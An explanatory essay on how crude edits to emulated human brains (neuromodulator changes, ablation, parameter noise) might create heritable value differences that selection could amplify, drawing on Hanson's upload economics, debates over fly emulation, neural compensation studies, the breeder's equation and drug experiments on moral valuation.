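# Crude brain edits as a source of heritable value differences in emulated minds

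## What is a crude edit to an emulated brain, and why would it matter for values?

A whole brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. Nobody has built one of a human, and neuroscientists dispute a company's claim to have built one of a fly. The idea interests people who think about the long-run future mainly because anyone who has the program can copy it, so one emulated person could become a thousand in an afternoon. If those copies came to want different things, and investors paid for more copies of some than of others, the mix of values in the population would shift. Biologists call this process evolution by selection, and it stops when the copies no longer differ.

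So it matters where new differences come from. Scanning more people supplies some, and crude edits might supply others. In a crude edit, someone changes a chemical setting in a copy, deletes some of its tissue or scrambles some of its numbers without understanding how the brain produces thought, and keeps the result if it turns out to be useful.

### Emulations, templates and copies

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, takes its definitions of "simulation" and "emulation" from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must match them by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if a user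 asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it has none.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared making an emulation, which he calls an "upload", to porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works. In a brain, the counterpart of the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Scanners would record each unit's state and connections, and modellers would supply a rule for how that state changes. Nobody would need to know what any large circuit is for. The result would be a working mind stored as a very long list of numbers, which would describe local details such as the strength of a synapse but would not be labelled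 with traits such as "patience". It is a large assumption that emulations would stay this opaque.

The operator of such a program can save the list at any moment and load it again later. A saved state from which an operator makes copies is called a template. Two copies of one template are identical when loaded and diverge as their experiences differ. Copies also need no upbringing. Hanson pointed out that a copy can immediately start work in any trade the original had learned.

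### What selection needs

Evolution by selection requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit the variations, and that some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Copying an emulated mind provides inheritance, at least at the start, because a copy begins with everything its template had, including its values. Differential reproduction occurs because somebody has to pay for the hardware and would rather pay for some copies than others. But copying doesn't create variation, since all copies of one template start with the same values.

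A rare variant can quickly come to dominate a population if it is copied faster than the rest. If a variant makes up a share *p* of the population and multiplies *w* times as fast as everyone else, its share after one round of copying is *pw* / (1 − *p* + *pw*). Suppose that one emulation in a population of a million will accept work on terms the rest refuse, and that investors double its copies every month while the number of other emulations stays the same. After 20 months, it has about 1.05 million copies, or about half of the population. After 27 months, its share is more than 99 percent.

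For comparison, Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. At that rate, 4.5 children per parent, a group that starts as one in a million people would need nine or ten generations, about 250 years, to become half of an otherwise steady population.

The same formula shows that the process ends when *p* gets close to 1, because the share then hardly changes, however large *w* is. Investors can keep doubling the population every month after that without changing its values.

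### Hanson's argument

Hanson set his 1994 scenario in a world where engineers can model small pieces of brain but cannot yet write software as capable as a person, so most income still comes from human work. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself around. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage, minus any loan repayments for the hardware, is above some minimum. As long as it is, she keeps agreeing to more copies. The copies compete with other lawyers and push the wage down until it nears the lowest wage any capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

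In this story, selection favours a value, the willingness to live and work on terms that most people would turn down. Hanson thought that selection on such traits in biological humans is too slow to keep up with a changing economy. Copying removes the delay and passes values from "parent" to "child" far more reliably than upbringing does. He expected other attitudes to shift too, with selection favouring emulations who regard the deletion of a recent copy as not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. He thought the wish for children was perhaps the hardest value to change.

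At first, this selection acts on differences among the people who were scanned. The values of the few people with the most extreme ones soon dominate. After that, Hanson wrote, values can evolve no faster than they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Selection has used up the original differences, so further change depends on new ones, which crude edits might supply.

Hanson saw ways to shorten the wait. Investors with foresight could look for candidates whose values are both extreme and pliable. Someone could also modify emulations crudely, with the digital counterpart of a mind-altering drug "or even torture", and repeat each trial from the same saved state. Hanson did not advocate this, but he expected that somebody somewhere would do it if it worked. He also guessed that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

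The reruns deserve more than the one sentence he gave them. A psychiatrist who tries a drug on a patient cannot take the trial back: the patient remembers it, gets older during it, and might have changed anyway. An operator who tries an edit on an emulation can load the same template twice, edit one copy, give both the same week and compare them. If the program is deterministic, or uses the same random numbers in both runs, every difference between the two copies comes from the edit. The template is untouched, so the operator can try ten thousand other edits from the same starting point and keep the copies that do best on some test, a procedure that breeders and drug companies would recognise as screening. (Whether anyone should do this to what may well be a person is another matter.)

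Hanson's essay is an economic thought experiment with no measurements, and one of its premises now looks weak because capable AI has arrived while human emulation remains far off. Emulated lawyers may therefore never set the price of legal work. His forecast that values would end up at whatever maximises a lineage's long-run financial return depends on that labour market. The bottleneck appears even without that market, whenever somebody repeatedly chooses which emulations to copy by any criterion that correlates with values and the differences among candidates begin to run out.

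### Three kinds of crude edit

Someone who can change any number in an emulation can do a lot, even without knowing how the numbers produce thought.

**Neuromodulator edits.** Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as serotonin and dopamine, that change how large groups of neurons respond. In an emulation, an editor could adjust their effects as settings, for example by making every neuron with one type of serotonin receptor respond 20 percent more strongly. This kind of edit is the closest counterpart to giving a drug.

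**Ablation** means deleting or silencing chosen neurons, connections or regions. For example, an editor could set every neuron's output to zero in the left amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe.

**Parameter noise** means randomly changing the numbers that set connection strengths and neuron properties. For example, an editor could multiply every connection strength in the frontal cortex by its own random factor between 0.95 and 1.05.

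Noise and neuromodulator edits can both affect millions of neurons, but in different ways. A reader commenting on the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that independent errors tend to cancel in a brain with a lot of redundancy, whereas a tiny dose of LSD pushes a whole signalling pathway in the same direction and can put the entire system into a different state.

A designed change works in the opposite order. The editor first decides what should be different, then finds the circuit that produces the present behaviour and alters it. The editor can therefore predict the effect before running the copy, whereas running the copy is the only way to learn the effect of a crude edit.

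Whether an edit is crude therefore depends on what people know and has little to do with the size of the change. Fly researchers have linked a neuron called oDN1 to forward walking. Silencing oDN1 in a simulated fly to stop it walking forward is a designed change, though a very small one, while silencing a hundred neurons picked at random from the fly's 140,000 is a crude edit.

Sex differences in flies offer a hint of how much a change to a few neurons could alter what an animal pursues. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reported in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) that just under 5 percent of the neurons in a male fly's brain either exist only in males or differ between the sexes. These neurons cluster in regions associated with decisions and the control of behaviour, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely common to both sexes. The differing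 neurons connect widely, so 12 percent of the neurons in the male brain show some difference in wiring. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the differences may be enough to drive courtship in males and egg laying in females.

This offers an editor only limited reassurance. Many of the neurons involved express two sex-determination genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, and evolution has had a very long time to make the sex differences work together. The fly is good evidence that a small change to a brain can redirect an animal's drives, but no evidence that a small change made blindly is likely to do so.

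### What counts as a value

Hanson used "values" to cover "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." Read literally, that includes passing desires, such as wanting lunch. The narrower meaning that matters for evolution is lasting preferences, desires and moral convictions, as shown in choices across many situations.

Suppose an editor changes some setting in a copy of the emulated lawyer, and the copy accepts half the wage that the template would have held out for. Several things could explain this. The copy may be unusually cheerful or listless, in which case it will haggle as usual once the mood passes. It may want the money as much as ever but have become worse at bargaining. It may have picked up a false belief, such as that wages have collapsed, in which case seeing current salaries will change its answer. Or it may care less than the template did about comfort and leisure.

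A value has changed only in the last case. A changed value should persist for months and remain after the copy is given correct information. It should also affect choices unrelated to wages, such as how the copy spends a free day or what it would give up for a friend. Reruns make these checks easier than they are with living people, because the operator can put the same edited copy through a hundred different situations, starting from the same state each time.

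A permanent change in mood may or may not be a change in values. An edit that leaves a copy permanently and mildly euphoric will affect thousands of its choices. Its values are the same if it still trades off money, honesty, comfort and company as it did before, only more happily, but they have changed if it stops caring what happens to itself or anyone else. An experimenter who watches the copy for an afternoon will often be unable to tell which has happened.

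An investor may have no reason to care whether an edit changed a copy's beliefs or its desires. Investors choose copies by their behavior, and an incurable false belief about wages would spread through the population as readily as a taste for hard work. The distinction matters for predicting what the population will eventually want, because evidence can correct a belief in a way that it can't correct a desire.

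### Where emulation stands

The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons in it, out of roughly 16,000. They put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A modeller also needs more than a wiring map, and nobody has yet simultaneously recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons.

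Work on flies is much further along. On March 8, 2026, Michael Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his San Francisco startup, Eon Systems, had produced "a real uploaded animal". He gave it "91% behavior accuracy", without explaining how the company had measured this, and credited four ingredients: the map of connections, the number of synapses in each connection as a measure of its strength, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple neuron model called leaky integrate-and-fire, in which a cell adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Andregg, who thanks Hanson as an adviser, also discusses future human uploads and lists "editable" among their attractions, in the same sentence as keeping their owner's values and moral intuitions.

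Two days later, Eon Systems published a more sober technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It described a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons, and a model of about 140,000 neurons computes the brain's response. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and passes it to ready-made controllers that move the legs.

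Critics focused on those controllers. Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, objected that the body model already contains the routines for walking and grooming, so even a random signal could produce something that looks like a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* similarly argues that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with a few simple rules (groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar, otherwise walk). Carboncopies adds that an upload should carry an individual's memories or synaptic strengths, and that a model without them is generic.

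Andregg replied in an interview with The Verge that uploading comes in levels. The critics have the stronger case, because a demonstration that would come out the same without the brain model cannot be evidence for the model, and in its own technical account Eon concedes most of the facts they rely on. The model does have other support, since in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues, who built it, showed that it could predict which neurons respond to particular tastes and touches and identify the pathways for feeding and grooming. So wiring alone carries information about what a brain does, but the model is still far from an emulation of a particular fly.

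The map of the male fly, published in September 2026, includes the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into movement and which Eon's fly lacked. The map covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Within days hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) checked what code he could find and concluded that most of these projects do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. He explains that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or the electrical properties of the cells at either end. Shiu's model deals with this by giving every neuron the same settings and scaling every connection by a single constant,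 found by trial and error.

Brain models still lack several features that an editor of values would most want. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most models leave out neuromodulation. Eon Systems says its virtual fly also largely lacks plasticity (the capacity of connections to change with experience), learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal. The virtual fly's response to sugar doesn't change with hunger, as a living fly's does.

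An emulation could meet the field's own minimum standard and still have no neuromodulators and no ability to learn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), requires a minimal emulation to include nearly all of the neurons, an accurate wiring map, diverse cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing as fine as that of spikes.

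Anyone with the fly model can already try ablation and parameter noise on it. They can't make a true neuromodulator edit, because the model has nothing for it to act on. They could turn up the model's one global constant, but that would strengthen every connection in the brain at once, whereas serotonin acts only on cells with the right receptors. The model also can't form long-term memories, so it can't be used to test whether an edited preference would survive a month of experience.

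## Does a copy inherit an edited value?

Every copy of an edited emulation starts with the edit in place. The copy is less certain to keep the value that the edit produced, because a working brain model changes many of its own parameters as it runs. After a month of experience, the edit may have disappeared, or it may still be in the file but no longer affect what the copy wants.

How long the edited copy of Hanson's lawyer keeps accepting half the usual wage depends on what the editor changed. If the editor changed only her passing state, such as which neurons are firing and how much serotonin surrounds them, her brain will overwrite it within hours or days. A change to a lasting parameter, such as the strength of a set of connections, stays until learning or some slower process alters it. The editor could also change the software that runs her brain instead of the brain's own numbers, for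 example by adding an instruction to multiply the response of one serotonin receptor by 1.2 at every step. The model neurons can't alter this setting, though they may be able to compensate for it.

Even a temporary state can be useful to an employer who repeatedly starts new copies from it. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested saving emulations regularly to find the moment at which each was most productive. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman also proposed replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state, to prevent "ideological drift". Copies would then inherit a good mood as reliably as a conviction. But no copy would remember the previous week, which may not matter for checking a single contract but would matter for running a law firm. An employer who wants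 copies to learn on the job therefore needs the edited value to last without these resets.

### How brains compensate

Living brains tend to undo changes. Tang, Hudson and Prinz (2012), in *Reducing the maximal calcium conductance in models of the pyloric network*, write that a circuit can recover from a disturbance only if it has a target level of activity, a way to measure its distance from that target, and a way to adjust its cells or connections. An emulation will recover this way only if its makers have modelled all three.

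Homeostatic plasticity is feedback of this kind. According to *Circuit-level theories for sensory dysfunction in autism* (2023), several such processes work together to keep the average firing rate of the main cells in the cortex near a set point. One of them is synaptic scaling, in which a neuron that has been too quiet strengthens its incoming connections. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (2024) describes the classic experiment, in which two days without firing produced this effect in cultured cortex. On the original account, the neuron multiplies all its inputs by the same factor, which preserves the ratios between them that hold what it has learned.

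If that account is right, the type of edit strongly affects whether it lasts. Scaling could completely reverse an edit that weakens every input to a neuron by 20 percent. If the edit weakens some inputs and strengthens others, scaling would restore the total but not the original pattern. Both edits would last in an emulation without scaling. Scaling does work in software. In *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits* (2024), simulated networks compensated after the experimenters turned one cell's excitatory inputs down or up.

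Feedback restores only what it measures, however. Srikanth and Narayanan (2023), in *Heterogeneous off-target impact of ion-channel deletion on intrinsic properties*, simulated neurons that regulate their own calcium, which rises with activity. Write *C* for a cell's calcium level, *C*\* for its target, *m* for the cell's production of one type of ion channel and *g* for the strength of the current those channels can carry. Then

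τ₁ d*m*/d*t* = *C*\* − *C*

τ₂ d*g*/d*t* = *m* − *g*

where τ₁ and τ₂ set the speed of each step. When calcium is too low, production of every channel type rises until calcium reaches the target. The two researchers took 78 model neurons with different settings, all within the range of real cells from the hippocampus, and deleted each of 11 channel types in turn. Every neuron got back to its calcium target. Many ended up with a different firing rate or a different response to rhythmic input, sometimes outside the range of real cells, and the same deletion had different results in different neurons. Some properties that had barely moved when the channel disappeared changed during the "recovery".

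None of these mechanisms measures anything like a preference. A brain could perfectly restore everything they do measure and still leave the lawyer with changed values, perhaps in a direction the editor did not intend.

Receptors adapt too. When a drug stimulates a receptor for weeks, cells often remove some of those receptors from their surface or make them less sensitive, so that the same dose does less. When a drug blocks a receptor, cells often make more of it. An emulation that models this would respond to a 20 percent boost at a serotonin receptor by cutting the number of receptors, and the lawyer's new attitude to wages might fade with them. If the editor then removed the boost, she would have too few receptors for a while, as in drug withdrawal. In an emulation with a fixed number of receptors, the boost would keep its full force for as long as the program ran. No long-term drug user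 has been in that position, so studies of a drug's first doses may be the better guide to what would happen. (If a drug works only because cells slowly adapt to it, as some psychiatrists think antidepressants do, the edit might never have the desired effect at all.)

Behaviour may change even if the software holds an edited setting fixed. The closest animal counterpart is a zebra finch experiment by Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*. They used a virus to make inhibitory neurons in a song region produce a toxin that permanently stopped them from signalling. By day 10 the birds' songs bore no resemblance to the originals. By about day 70 the old songs were back, although the region's night-time activity was still well below normal. Anyone who had tested the birds only in the first month would have recorded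 a large and apparently permanent change.

Recovery after injury can also depend on a spare route. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion methods, gives the example of two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements in primates. Losing one causes only a temporary deficit, but losing both causes a lasting one. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird case in which silencing one region disrupted behaviour by disturbing activity in a downstream region. The behaviour returned once the downstream region had adjusted. An emulation with no plasticity would have the spare route but could not make this adjustment, so damage that an animal recovers from in days might be permanent in the emulation.

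Researchers disagree about how reliably living circuits compensate. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, part of a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives a stomach rhythm of about one cycle a second, and continues to do so for days in a dish. Cutting one nerve removes the cluster's supply of neuromodulators and immediately slows the rhythm. More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal*, report that the order and relative timing of firing return nearly to normal within a day, and that speed partly recovers. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, followed 19 cut and 9 intact preparations for six days and found no recovery in either the firing pattern or its speed.

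The two groups differ less on speed than this suggests. In the preparations that More-Potdar and Golowasch tested at a series of temperatures, the rhythm at 12°C averaged 1.27 cycles a second before the cut, 0.36 half an hour afterwards and 0.48 a day later, so most of the slowing remained. A lasting change in neuromodulation can therefore have a lasting effect even in tissue that has all its natural means of compensating.

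### How much of a gain do copies keep?

Breeders have long had to separate what a parent passes on from what was luck. Heritability, written *h*², is the share of the variation in a measured trait that comes from inherited differences. If breeders keep only parents that score *S* above the average, they can expect the offspring to score

*R* = *h*²*S*

above it. This is the breeder's equation. In animals, *h*² leaves out some genetic differences, because each parent passes on only half its genes and in new combinations. An emulation passes on everything, so *h*² is just the variance of the true differences divided by the variance of the test scores.

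Suppose a test measures willingness to work for low pay, on a scale where the standard deviation among people is 1. An editor loads many copies of one template and gives each a different crude edit. The edits spread the copies' true values with a standard deviation of 0.5, and random error in the test also has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both variances are 0.25, so *h*² is 0.5, and the scores have a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top 10 percent average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so *S* is about 1.24. The gain is only about 0.62 because half of the top scorers' lead came from random error in the test.

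Averaging ten reruns of each edited copy cuts the error variance to 0.025, which raises *h*² to about 0.91 and the gain to about 0.84. Even with a perfect test, this rule for choosing winners could produce a gain of at most 0.88, which is 1.755 times the spread the edits created.

| Test | *h*² | Winners' lead in scores (*S*) | Gain in their copies (*R*) | Spread of true values among winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
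| One run | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| No error | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The editor has to vary the tasks or the random numbers across the ten reruns, because a deterministic program that repeats the same week will make the same mistakes and get the same score.

Reruns also can't correct for a passing state. If an edited copy is in an unusually agreeable mood when the editor saves it, all ten runs begin in that mood. Suppose half the variance the edits created comes from states that fade within a month and are unrelated to the lasting changes. The winners' copies will then be 0.84 ahead on the first day but only about 0.42 ahead a month later. Letting each edited copy live for a month or more before testing it would remedy this, but it is much slower (a later section covers what reruns require).

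Selection with a better test removes the differences between copies faster, as the last column of the table shows. An editor who copies only the best performer removes them completely. If a hundred edited copies had ten runs each, the best performer would be about 1.2 ahead on average, but its descendants' scores would differ only by luck. Any further gain would have to come from new edits to the winner or from new experience. If a new batch of edits created the same spread of 0.5, keeping the top 10 percent again would add another 0.84.

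Experience is a more useful source of heritable value differences in emulated minds than in biology, because a copy inherits whatever its template has learned. Hanson expected a member of a million-copy family to try hard to be different from the rest, including in its values. He cited as evidence that identical twins who live together differ more than those reared apart, but gave no source for this. Even if he is right, the editor can't control which way the copies' values drift.

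### Would the same edit work in someone else?

An edit that succeeds in one template should have the same initial effect in every copy of that template. It may have a different effect in another person's emulation, because similar behaviour can come from quite different settings. Eve Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important parameters of the crab's stomach circuits vary two- to six-fold between animals, although healthy crabs all produce a good enough rhythm.

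Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) had shown by simulation how this is possible. They built 20,250,000 versions of a three-neuron model of the same circuit in lobsters, combining different versions of each neuron with different strengths for each of seven connections. Of these, 452,516 (2.2 percent) matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 rhythm features tested. The matching circuits included every combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven connections could be anything from absent to very strong. The seventh nearly always had to be weak. Greatly strengthening that connection would therefore spoil the rhythm in almost any of these circuits, while the effect of most other edits would depend on the circuit's other settings.

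The same change can even have opposite effects. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) used a computer to connect pairs of isolated crab neurons so that each inhibited the other and they fired in turn. In "release" circuits, the active neuron stopped firing, which freed its partner from inhibition. In "escape" circuits, the inhibited neuron started firing despite the inhibition and silenced its partner. The researchers then increased a current that helps an inhibited neuron recover. This sped up the rhythm in the escape circuits, because the inhibited neurons recovered sooner, but slowed it in the release circuits, because the extra current kept the active neuron firing for longer.

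At some settings the two kinds of circuit ran at similar speeds and fired similar numbers of spikes, and Morozova and colleagues concluded that it is practically impossible to tell them apart from their normal firing alone. (They were not identical: neurons in release circuits fired for about 42 percent of each cycle, against 20 percent in escape circuits.)

Whole animals also show hidden differences of this kind. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, disconnected the same nerve in the brains of sea slugs that had all produced normal swimming signals. A key neuron's bursts fell from six to two in one brain, but only from six to five in another. The strength of one inhibitory connection accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the damage. Strengthening or weakening that connection changed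 how badly the cut impaired swimming, but had no effect on swimming before the cut. An editor who knew about the connection could have predicted much of the result, but an edit made with that knowledge would not be entirely crude.

Other evidence suggests that some effects do carry over from one animal to another. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022), cutting off neuromodulators in 141 crabs roughly halved firing rates and doubled cycle length on average, although individual animals lost their regular rhythm to very different degrees. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) reports that several neuromodulators acting together at moderate levels make different animals' circuits behave more alike, so changing several settings slightly may carry over better than changing one a lot. In the leech simulations of *Synaptic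 Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* (2019), one set of cell properties reproduced the individual outputs of six different animals as long as connection strengths stayed close to those measured, so cells seem more interchangeable than connections, at least in that circuit.

These are small circuits that produce rhythms, and a person's values presumably depend on far more neurons and on a lifetime of learning. That gives two people more ways to differ, so an editor would probably have to screen edits again for each new template. How much of the earlier screening carries over depends on the correlation between the edits' effects in one person and in another. If that correlation were 0.3 and the edits created the same spread in both people, edits that gained 0.84 in the first person would gain about 0.25 in the second. Nobody has measured this correlation for values. The closest human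 evidence is the variation in how people react to the same drug or injury.

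## How far do changes in neuromodulators shift what people value?

Doctors have been roughly editing the neuromodulators of living people for decades by giving them drugs. In the experiments that come closest to measuring a value, an ordinary dose shifts people by about half a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile, which is well within the normal human range. Most of these shifts seem to last only as long as the dosing continues, and it is often hard to tell whether a drug has changed what people want, how they feel or how well they restrain themselves.

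### What a neuromodulator does

Most of the brain's serotonin comes from a few small clusters of neurons in the brainstem, whose fibres reach almost every other region. Dopamine also comes mostly from small clusters, whose fibres go mainly to the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Both chemicals act by binding to receptors on the receiving cells.

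One thing they can change is gain. A simple model neuron fires at a rate

*r* = *f*(*g*(*I* − *θ*))

where *I* is its input, *θ* is a threshold, *f* is an S-shaped curve and *g* is the gain. Raising *g* leaves the wiring alone but makes the cell respond more sharply to small differences in input. In a circuit that compares two options, that can turn a slight preference into a firm one.

Neuromodulators can also change how fast a brain learns from reward. In a standard model, each experience of an option updates its expected value *V* by the rule

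*V* ← *V* + *α*(*R* − *V*)

where *R* is the reward received and *α* is the learning rate. Dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference in brackets, which is the surprise. Suppose an editor doubles the learning rate for good surprises and leaves it alone for bad ones. A copy that keeps making a fair bet, winning or losing one dollar with equal chance, will come to value the bet at about 33 cents, although its true average is zero. The copy behaves normally on the first day and acquires its taste for gambling over the following weeks. (Whether this is a new value or a stubborn mistake about the odds is debatable.)

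### One setting or thousands?

A global setting gives an editor very little choice. Suppose an editor can adjust *k* settings and wants to change several values, such as the price a copy puts on its own comfort and the price it puts on other people's. For small edits, the result is roughly

Δ*v* = *J*Δ*s*

where Δ*s* lists the changes to the settings, Δ*v* lists the changes in values, and *J* is a table with one column per setting, giving its effect on each value. With *k* settings, copies can differ in at most *k* independent directions. A single serotonin setting allows one. The editor can turn it up or down, and every value it affects moves in a fixed proportion to the others. Global settings for dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine would bring the number of directions to four.

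Targeting receptors would give an editor many more settings to change. Humans have at least 14 types of serotonin receptor, some of which excite cells while others inhibit them, and each region has its own mixture. A pill can favour one or two types, but the blood carries it to every region. In an emulation that models the receptors, an editor could boost one type in one region. If the editor divides the brain into 100 regions, serotonin alone has 14 × 100 = 1,400 settings. Many would do almost nothing, because the region has few receptors of that type, and many others would have nearly the same effect on behaviour. Nobody knows how many useful settings would remain. These edits would still be crude, since the editor would need to know only where the receptors are.

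### The price of an electric shock

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) provides the best measurement of a drug's effect on a value. The researchers gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin from synapses. Another 86 took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

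The experimenters set an electric shock to a level that each volunteer found mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The volunteer always kept the money, but in some choices an anonymous stranger would receive the shocks. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

For each volunteer, the researchers estimated a number *κ* between 0 and 1 from the choices. If one option brings Δ*m* more money and Δ*s* more shocks than the other, the volunteer values it more by

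Δ*V* = (1 − *κ*)Δ*m* − *κ*Δ*s*

Someone with *κ* = 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with *κ* close to 1 will pay a great deal to avoid one. Leaving out an adjustment for people's tendency to weigh losses more than gains, a person is indifferent when the price per shock is *κ*/(1 − *κ*). This price is an exchange rate between two things people care about, which is close to what economists mean by a preference.

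The shifts below are in standard deviations of *κ*, calculated from the paper's test statistics and group sizes.

| Who gets the shock | Price on placebo | Price on citalopram | Shift from citalopram | Shift from levodopa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p | +0.59 | +0.07 |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p | +0.48 | −0.24 |

Over the session, volunteers on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for strangers than those on placebo. Levodopa had no clear effect on the price volunteers put on shocks to themselves or to strangers, but it narrowed the gap between the two prices by about 0.45 standard deviations. Volunteers on levodopa also gave strangers about ten more shocks than those on placebo.

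Crockett and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Neither drug changed how much pain people could take. Hesitancy on citalopram could not account for the results either, because it should have reduced shocks only when pressing a key would add them, and in half of the design volunteers pressed a key to remove shocks. Volunteers on citalopram reported feeling somewhat more "feeble", "troubled" and "incompetent", though these differences could have been chance. Adjusting for them left the effect on both prices only just statistically significant, so mood may explain part of it.

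The size of the effect is also uncertain. With about 45 people in each group, the true shift in the price people put on their own pain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.0 standard deviations. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

Citalopram moved both prices by about the same amount, and Crockett and colleagues suspect that serotonin affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general. If the effect runs in reverse, an employer who turned serotonin down to make Hanson's lawyer care less about her own discomfort would also make her care less about other people's.

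Adjusting a second setting would help the employer change one value without changing the other. Suppose the employer wants to lower the lawyer's concern for her own pain by 0.5 standard deviations and leave her concern for others unchanged. If the effects in the table are exact, reversible and additive, the employer could do this by lowering serotonin by about 0.7 times the effect of the citalopram dose and dopamine by about 1.4 times the effect of the levodopa dose. The levodopa figures are much too uncertain to rely on for this, but any two settings that move the two values in different proportions could be combined in the same way.

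*Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* notes that a single dose of a drug like citalopram can paradoxically lower serotonin in the regions that serotonin neurons send their fibres to. An editor who boosted every serotonin receptor to copy citalopram's effect might therefore get the opposite effect.

Earlier experiments make it less likely that citalopram lowered serotonin in the parts of the brain that affect these choices. In a 2010 double-blind crossover study, summarised in NEJM Clinician, Crockett's group gave citalopram to 24 healthy volunteers, with a placebo and a noradrenaline drug for comparison. On citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to say that it was wrong to harm one person to save several, at least when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money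 and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. According to the review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, people on a diet that temporarily lowers serotonin reject more unfair offers. If citalopram had lowered serotonin in the relevant parts of the brain, both treatments should have pushed people the same way.

In a 2010 study, citalopram had stronger effects on people who scored high on empathy, so the same edit would probably affect some templates more than others.

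Research on oxytocin gives reason to be careful with all single-dose results. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that a nasal spray of this hormone made people hand more money to a stranger who might not return any. When Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with several hundred people, they found no overall effect. The citalopram result has somewhat better support, because it agrees with the 2010 experiment and because lighter volunteers, who got more of the drug per kilogram, showed larger effects.

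### Gambling and dopamine

People with Parkinson's disease take dopamine drugs for years, so they can show the effects of a long-lasting change in dopamine signalling. Some take levodopa, and some take dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. The DOMINION study, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, examined 3,090 patients. MDedge reports that 17 percent of those on agonists had an impulse-control disorder, compared with 7 percent of the others. Pathological gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating were each at least twice as common among patients on agonists.

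The typical patient may have changed only moderately, although the change in these figures looks large. Suppose everyone has some tendency towards such behaviour, the strength of that tendency follows a bell curve, and doctors diagnose a disorder above some threshold. Then a shift of about half a standard deviation in the average raises the share above the threshold from 7 to 17 percent.

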